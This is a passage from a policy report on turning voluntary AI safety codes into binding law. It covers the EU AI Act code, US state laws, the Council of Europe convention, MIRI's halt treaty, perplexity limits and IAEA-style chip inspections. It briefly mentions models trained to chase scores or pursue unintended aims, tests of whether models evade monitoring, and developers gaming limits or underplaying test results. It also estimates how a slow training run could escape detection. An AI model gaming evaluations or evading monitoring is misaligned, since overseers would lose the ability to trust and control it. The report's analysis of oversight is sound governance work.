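| Bribery, 1994 | After 3½ years | None | United States | Yes, American firms | Yes, from May 1997 |
| Missiles, 2002 | No | None comparable | None evident | Not evident | Partly |
| Radioactive sources, 2003 | No | Local ones | None evident | Not evident | Largely |
| Outer space, proposed 2007 | Never adopted | Satellite collision, 2009 | None; the EU sought a voluntary code | Not evident | Disputed |

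In all three successful cases, negotiators began with a text that experts had already debated, and for chemicals they also had a procedure that officials had used. The cases differed in other ways, since only the nuclear guidelines became binding straight after an accident and only the bribery treaty had an obvious commercial lobby. This preparation matters most after an accident, because public pressure fades and governments may have only a few months in which they will sign almost any sensible agreement. But having a text is not enough. The code on radioactive sources is fairly detailed, and nobody has turned it into a treaty.

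These cases can't support much more than that. They were chosen because their outcomes are known and instructive, so the even split between success and failure doesn't show how often codes become binding. Four possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and with only six cases, many other explanations would also fit. Sponsors are also easier to identify in hindsight where a treaty exists. The space code is an awkward comparison too, because it was never adopted even as a voluntary code.

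The pattern suggests that the first AI promises to become binding will be those that call for a definite act. Publishing a safety framework is one, and so is reporting an incident, once someone has added a definition and a deadline. Legislators can do little with a duty to take "appropriate measures". Apart from the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which governments negotiated separately, promises have so far become binding only in the laws of the EU and a few American states, starting with publishing frameworks and reporting incidents.

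### The EU attaches a code to a law

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

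The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can follow the code to show that it meets the Act's requirements. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another way that it meets them.

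The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. On the three scales of legalization, the Act supplies the obligation, the code supplies most of the precision, and the Commission supplies the outside authority that the Hiroshima code lacks.

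The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

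More of the largest developers signed the EU code than the Paris Call, even though the EU code asks for much more. Google, for instance, signed the EU code but not the Paris Call. This is probably because signing the EU code makes an existing legal duty easier to meet, while declining to sign the Paris Call had no consequences for a company.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The EU has delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, by 16 months, but that delay does not affect these powers.

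However, the Commission enforces the Act, not the code. Suppose a signatory takes eight days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has missed the code's deadline, but the Commission can fine it only by showing that eight days was an undue delay under the Act. The code will probably influence what counts as undue, for Meta as well as for the companies that signed. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which is another modest reason to sign.

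Law can shape voluntary codes in turn. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) describes an OECD analysis of the first company reports under the Hiroshima code. Companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that has to write a risk assessment for the EU can adapt it for the G7.

### American states and the federal order

California was the first American state to turn the Seoul promise into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also follow their frameworks, and a developer that doesn't can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

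The Seoul commitments had no penalty, but California's attorney general can now sue. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, though, and may loosen them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might advise a client to promise less, since the client can be sued over every definite statement in its framework. The fines are also small for these companies. One with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the prospect of a public lawsuit is likely to worry it more than the fine.

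New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further on outside checks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law signed there in July 2026 as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

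These three states can regulate the largest American developers, which all want to do business there, but the states can't organise cooperation between governments. California's incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, for example, so the Australian government would not have learned of the Medicare breach through SB 53 alone. Congress could also override the state laws with a federal one, which might be weaker.

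The federal government has kept its own arrangement voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early access to models, officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention testing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the only purpose it gives for the 30 days of access is to decide whether a model is covered, and that it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. NIST, the federal standards institute, has only a consultative role, although its AI centre already had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. It isn't clear whether the two schemes will connect.

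An order like this can become binding in practice without any new law, as the White House's later control over access to the most advanced cybersecurity models suggests. Such rules can be strict, but they lack most of what makes law useful to the people it binds, because a company can't appeal against them and the next president can quickly drop them.

### Do codes delay law?

Some critics think codes make binding rules less likely. After an alarming incident, voters want their government to act. A code lets ministers announce something within weeks, companies can point to their signatures when a legislator proposes a bill, and by the time anyone learns that the promises were weak, the public has lost interest. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns of this effect in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).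 He thinks purely technical standards would solve the companies' problems while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Another Brookings commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, describes relying only on industry self-regulation as "somewhere between naïveté and hubris" and calls for Congress to act first because international agreements seem years away.

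The American federal record fits the complaint. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from companies in 2023, and three years later the federal government was still relying on voluntary access and a voluntary accord. The codes on missiles and radioactive sources have each lasted more than twenty years without a treaty. The bribery case gives a rough measure of the harm from delay. Four years after the OECD's first recommendation, companies were still allegedly paying bribes, legally, to win contracts worth billions.

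But a delay that follows a code is not necessarily caused by it. Congress has struggled to pass technology laws of every kind, and the missile powers were unlikely to accept binding limits in 2002 even without the Hague Code. Showing that a code caused the delay would require finding a bill or draft treaty that had enough support until the code was introduced. None of the six cases offers a clear example.

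Voluntary codes for AI mostly haven't prevented binding laws in recent years. The European Commission helped write the Hiroshima code, and the EU still finished the AI Act in 2024. California's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53 three months after the Seoul summit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. SB 53 became law a year later. Anthropic, which already had its own framework, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A company that already keeps a promise loses little when the law requires its competitors to do the same. The American exporters who wanted everyone else to stop paying bribes were in a similar position.

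So a code may well speed up law on promises that leading companies already keep, but do nothing for promises they find expensive, such as waiting for outside tests. That would also explain why the new state laws have strong requirements for publishing documents but few rules on when a developer must hold a model back.

A code is less likely to become a permanent substitute for binding rules if governments set a date for replacing it. At Rio they set a deadline of 2000 for the chemicals treaty, and negotiators finished two years early. The EU wrote its code of practice under an Act that already had an enforcement date. The G7 set no date for replacing the Hiroshima code.

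### Wheeler's proposal

Wheeler urges governments to accept the companies' own offer, the US-led standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed at Évian, on two conditions. Civil society and governments must help write the standards, and the standards must be enforceable, because a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". He also wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, including whether they give smaller developers fair access to models and computing power, and he wants audits to check this. His aims therefore concern competition as much as catastrophic risk.

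He cites as precedents the Financial Action Task Force, with its blacklist, and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold. The Basel Committee is the closer fit. It has no power over any bank, but national regulators adopt its standards and enforce them at home. An AI standards body could work the same way. Experts from several countries would agree on, say, which tests a model must undergo before release, and each government would make those tests compulsory for developers under its jurisdiction.

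This could be faster than a treaty and stricter than the present codes, and companies would have one set of tests to prepare for instead of several. But it would be hard to find regulators to enforce it. The Commission could enforce such a standard in the EU, and California or New York could refer to it in their laws. No US federal agency has the power to make a developer pass a test before release, and Executive Order 14409 rules out creating a licensing scheme of that kind. If the United States led the standards body without such a power, it would be writing rules for other governments to enforce, largely against American companies.

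## What a binding treaty would add

Governments that adopted standards of the kind Wheeler wants could still decide whether to enforce them. A treaty would make enforcement a legal duty. One treaty on AI already exists, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024.

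### The Council of Europe's convention

More than two years later, the convention is still not binding on anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect three to four months after it gets them. If the last of the four missing ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

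Parties to the convention commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, set up independent oversight at home and give people a way to complain. They must also require tests before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". The convention has no compute threshold and no list of dangerous capabilities.

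Much of what worries governments about frontier AI falls outside the convention. It excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. It also mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights. A company could therefore train the world's most capable model, and its government would have few duties under the convention until the model was released. The exception for tests might cover an accident like the Hugging Face hack, but the wording is unclear.

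The convention also gives governments much freedom in how they deal with private companies. The first drafts applied to public and private bodies alike, but the negotiators dropped this in the draft of July 2023 (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The talks were confidential, so nobody can document which states insisted on the change. Under the final text, each party must "address" the risks from companies and declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. According to the convention's official explanatory report, such measures can be voluntary, so a government could try to fulfil a binding duty about AI companies by pointing to a code of conduct.

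On the three scales of legalization, the convention would rate high on obligation once in force, but low on precision and delegation. Parties would report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, which could make recommendations but not give orders. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the jurist Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but so far mainly lets governments signal their support. Stoyanova, however, argues that broad duties are not necessarily weak, because they cover every AI system, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk and has exceptions that let some escape the strict rules.

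### What ratification changes

Signing a treaty has a small legal effect even before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it won't join. Ratification has a much larger effect because it binds the state to the treaty's terms once the treaty is in force.

A treaty in force binds the state, so the duty passes to the next government. A new administration that wanted to leave would have to give notice of withdrawal and comply until the notice period ended. It also couldn't cite domestic law to excuse a breach.

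A treaty on frontier AI would oblige each party to make its developers follow the rules, usually by passing a law. Regulators and courts could then enforce that law, and a later government that lost interest would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it. The need for legislation is also why ratification takes so long. Portfolio lists parliamentary votes, consultations between ministries, legal reviews and the drafting of new rules among the causes of delay. The European Parliament consented to the Council of Europe's convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU already had the AI Act to carry out the convention.

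A treaty can also name a court or arbitrator, so that one party can bring a case without asking the other's permission each time. The Council of Europe's convention instead requires parties to settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means that they both choose.

Finally, a breach of a treaty makes some forms of retaliation lawful. Suppose a trade agreement forbids two states to restrict chip exports to each other, and no exception applies. One of them then lets a developer skip tests that an AI treaty requires. The other could respond with what lawyers call a countermeasure, suspending chip exports until the tests took place. If only a code required the tests, the same suspension would break the trade agreement. Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, and it can't use force.

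The Vienna Convention also lets any party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others. A state that had stopped large training runs could lawfully restart them once a rival broke the ban. This makes joining less risky, but it also means that one cheat could bring down the whole treaty.

### What ratification leaves as it was

States can still stay out of a binding treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later left. Some states may not be able to join at first. China took no part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it can join only if it is invited after the convention takes effect, with the unanimous consent of the parties.

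Countries can also make reservations, formal statements that exclude or change a rule for them, unless the treaty forbids this. The Council of Europe's convention allows only one kind, which lets a federal country limit its obligations where its constitution gives power to its states, provided that the central government complies. The United States could use this clause, which would leave some of the work to California and the other states.

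A party can also withdraw from the convention at any time without giving a reason. A government that gave notice in early January would no longer be bound from 1 May.

A binding treaty does not ensure results either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues whose title states that international treaties have "mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Treaties did better when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. The Council of Europe's convention has neither feature. The two proposals below do try to provide enforcement.

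### A proposal to halt the race to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes that governments stop development until people learn to control such systems, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

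The agreement would divide new training runs into three bands:

| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so no one could lawfully train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

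To enforce the bands, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner could hardly break the ban with an unmonitored cluster. But the same chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so the approval rule would partly depend on owners' honesty.

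The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on some research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a limit on compute alone would gradually fail. Governments would prohibit work that advances general AI or undermines verification, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work. They propose checking on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

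The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Members would therefore deny AI chips and the equipment for making them to states outside the agreement, impose sanctions if necessary and, as a last resort, disrupt a project by other means. States that joined would get security and access to computing for permitted uses.

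Governments wouldn't have to accept all of this at once. They could begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add the restrictions as political support grew. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI text from If Anyone Builds It, would set a faster schedule, giving parties 120 days after the treaty enters into force to move their large chip clusters into declared facilities.

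Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and the end of the American lead. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. A reader who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

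A binding treaty may also come late. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before anyone had trained AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because once such AI existed, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since said that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's 2026 models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. An agreement signed now might need those more invasive controls from the start.

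### A treaty that stops a model only on evidence

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and then recommended a milder one, a "conditional AI safety treaty". It has no general ban. Developers could train models of any size, but above a compute threshold they would come under supervision:

- Government AI safety institutes would test each model during development, with access to its inner workings.
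- Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
- Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute they use.
- If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause the model's development.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would have to include both the United States and China to be effective.

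This would be much less disruptive than a halt if most models turned out to be safe. But it depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are immature. A small change in the wording of a question can alter the result, and no tester can foresee every way a model might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

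Suppose the tests of a new model are inconclusive. Under MIRI's agreement, a model above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal anyway. The conditional treaty is ambiguous. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but states have to order a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. Negotiators would have to decide what happens when the institutes can't reach either conclusion, which could be the case for many models with today's tests.

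Choosing who does the testing is also difficult. Security rules may allow an institute to examine only models from its own country, so other countries would have to accept its results. American and Chinese institutes would both be tempted to go easy on their own companies, since an American institute, for example, would be deciding whether an American company had to stop while its Chinese rivals carried on. The White House's request in September to delay British tests shows that even close allies have such difficulties, and the US and China would have more.

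### What should the limit measure?

Both proposals rely on training compute, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. But researchers disagree widely about where to set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at anything from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would reach the lowest threshold in about a day and a half.

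Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many used far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A treaty that applied only above 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would have missed most of the models that a leading developer released that year.

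Tested capability is closer to what governments fear. If they want to prevent AI from helping novices make pathogens, they can test whether a model can give that help. But they can test a model only after at least part of its training, when it may already be dangerous. Tests also go out of date as models master them. And a developer that would lose its product if the model crossed a limit has little reason to bring out the model's full abilities in a test.

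OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a third quantity. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by perplexity, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Pachocki had argued for this measure earlier that month in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

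Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text piece by piece and assigns a probability p to each piece, or token, before seeing it. Its loss is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code is a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 is a perplexity of 2.5. OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently at a loss of about 0.76, which is a perplexity of 2.1.

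Loss falls when developers find better methods as well as when they use more compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR researcher, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better basis than compute alone for this reason. Pachocki also expects it to stay informative after today's benchmarks become too easy. But he acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so negotiators couldn't use the curve to determine a safe limit.

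Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, and this can greatly increase its abilities without changing the loss. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from a general index of capability:

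| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Lower loss means better prediction, so a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. For example, a company could leave most code out of pretraining so that the model scores badly on a test made of code, then teach it to program afterwards. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score or pursue aims its developers never intended.

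Comparing models from different companies would also be hard, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which affect the result. OpenAI measured its models on private code that its rivals don't have. A treaty would need a common test text that no developer had seen, and someone trustworthy to keep it secret.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants resident outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Combined measures would be harder to cheat than a single number, but also harder to write into a treaty, because the parties would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. Compute is probably still the best trigger for an inspection under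 a treaty, although it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe. It is the only one of the three quantities that outsiders can check without access to the model.

### Treaties are slow

Work on the Council of Europe's convention began in 2019, and seven years later the convention isn't in force. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have taken longer. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules,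 so 15 years of talks may produce another non-binding code.

Supporters of treaties can reply that disagreement caused most of this delay, and that governments can move fast when they are frightened, as they did after Chernobyl. States can also apply a treaty provisionally while their parliaments consider it, or start with a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report advice that the convention should list those protocols and set dates for negotiating them. This would help with drafting, but it would not resolve a disagreement over whether to have binding rules at all, which is where the autonomous weapons talks were stuck.

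### The leading powers will not sign

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention under President Biden but has not ratified it, and President Trump's talks with China have produced no binding text on AI. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the risk, but that is a political forecast, and their draft can't bring the change about. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people will respond only to evidence of actual harm, so they want compulsory incident reports in the meantime.

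A treaty can at least remove one reason for refusing to join. Like the bribery convention, an AI treaty could be written to take effect only after the main competitors, the United States and China, had ratified it. Each could then ratify without slowing its own companies before the other did, although either could block the treaty by not ratifying.

If some states stay out of a treaty, the others could go ahead and use trade as an incentive to join. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Trager and others in which an international organization would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The plan would be powerful if the US and China adopted it. Without them, its members would mostly restrict their own access to the best models.

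### Thresholds age

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If negotiators had fixed a compute limit when work on the Council of Europe's convention began, seven years of progress at that rate would have made the limit about 2,000 times too lax (3^7 = 2,187). Single discoveries can be worse because they come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own.

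A treaty could allow frequent changes to its thresholds. Proposals range from a yearly meeting of the parties to a review every couple of months. Under MIRI's earlier draft, the head of a new agency could change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it, by majority vote if necessary. By contrast, an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

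Fast revision makes a treaty harder to ratify. If a council can lower the limit by majority vote, it could outlaw training runs by a country's companies over that government's objection. Legislatures will hesitate to give foreigners this power, and the countries with the most to lose will demand a veto.

A compute limit can't work for ever, even if it is revised often. With a threefold gain each year, the limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and later to the level of an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. So they also want to restrict research, which may be the hardest part of their agreement for a democracy to accept.

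## How an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA would work

A treaty can limit the compute used in a training run, but someone has to check that states comply. The IAEA has done comparable work with nuclear material for more than sixty years, and many proposals for an AI agency borrow its methods.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons first declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has, in what form and where. It also describes the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where someone could divert material. It then reports what comes in and what goes out.

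Inspectors then check the records against the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and on numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again, although the seal can't prevent theft.

For each period, the inspectors work out how much is missing:

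missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 88 kg. Then 2 kg is missing, perhaps only through measurement error. The agency compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state might be able to turn it into a weapon in that time.

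This accounting works less well at very large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without exceeding its margin of error. Inspectors there depend more on cameras and frequent checks.

If a state can't or won't explain a discrepancy, the matter goes to the IAEA's board of 35 governments. The board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency's own penalties, withdrawing technical help and suspending a member's rights, are mild.

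### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly found its declared material in order while it secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at a site they visited. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had ordered it to open any site they asked to see. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which binds only the states that accept it. The protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places where a state has declared no material.

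Inspectors discovered that North Korea's declaration was false within about a year of their first visit, but other governments failed to stop it from getting a bomb over the next thirteen years. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at once. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more. It then refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but later collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

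On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by not cooperating fully over undeclared material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said no state may do this. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

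Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, by the agency's calculation. That contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Since then inspectors have been unable to check what happened to it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but none of the other facilities, and that the agency cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing. (This is an admission of ignorance. The agency has not found that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one.)

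The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, asked for immediate access at a Council meeting in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran had not granted it by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

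The agency had a good estimate of the stockpile until two governments bombed the sites, and has not had one since. Threats to sabotage data centres could likewise undermine inspections of them, because a state that expects an attack has a strong reason to keep inspectors from learning where everything is.

### Chips in place of plutonium

An AI agency could follow the same steps with chips and data centres:

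| Step | Nuclear safeguards | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Material and plant designs | Data centres, chips by serial number, large training runs |
| Measure | Count, weigh and sample | Count chips, read power meters and usage records |
| Seal | Numbered seals and cameras | Tamper-evident casings, signed reports from the chips |
| Judge a gap | 8 kg of plutonium | Enough unexplained chip time for a forbidden run |
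| Report a breach | Board to Security Council | Board to the Council, or to the states that export chips |

The fourth row is the hardest to apply to AI. Plutonium is a stock, so if 8 kg has gone, the closing balance will be 8 kg short. Compute is more like electricity. A chip can be used for three months on a forbidden run and still be in its rack, looking the same as before. An agency could count chips to find out whether any were missing, but it would also have to know what the remaining chips had been used for.

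Belfield aptly compares training with uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material with the same machines, so inspectors have to do more than count them. They can take samples and have a laboratory test them for traces of enriched uranium, but they couldn't check chips this way because a finished training run leaves no residue on them.

An AI treaty that copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for the recognised nuclear-weapon states would leave out the United States and China, which together have most of the world's compute. Inspectors would instead have to start with these two countries, which nuclear inspectors mostly leave alone. Either country could also veto any action by the Security Council, so enforcement would have to rely more on the threat of losing chip imports, at least against smaller states.

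### Finding a large training run

Take a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, on chips that can do 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. The run then needs

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 7,900 years of work for a single chip. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so a developer in a hurry needs about 32,000 chips. With two years, or 63 million seconds, about 4,000 are enough.

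If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the fast run takes about 45 megawatts. Such a site needs a large grid connection and gives off a lot of heat, so satellites and power companies have a fair chance of detecting it. The slow run takes under 6 megawatts and could sit in a commercial data centre without attracting attention. It also needs fewer chips than the roughly 5,000 that a single smuggling network is estimated to have moved before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025.

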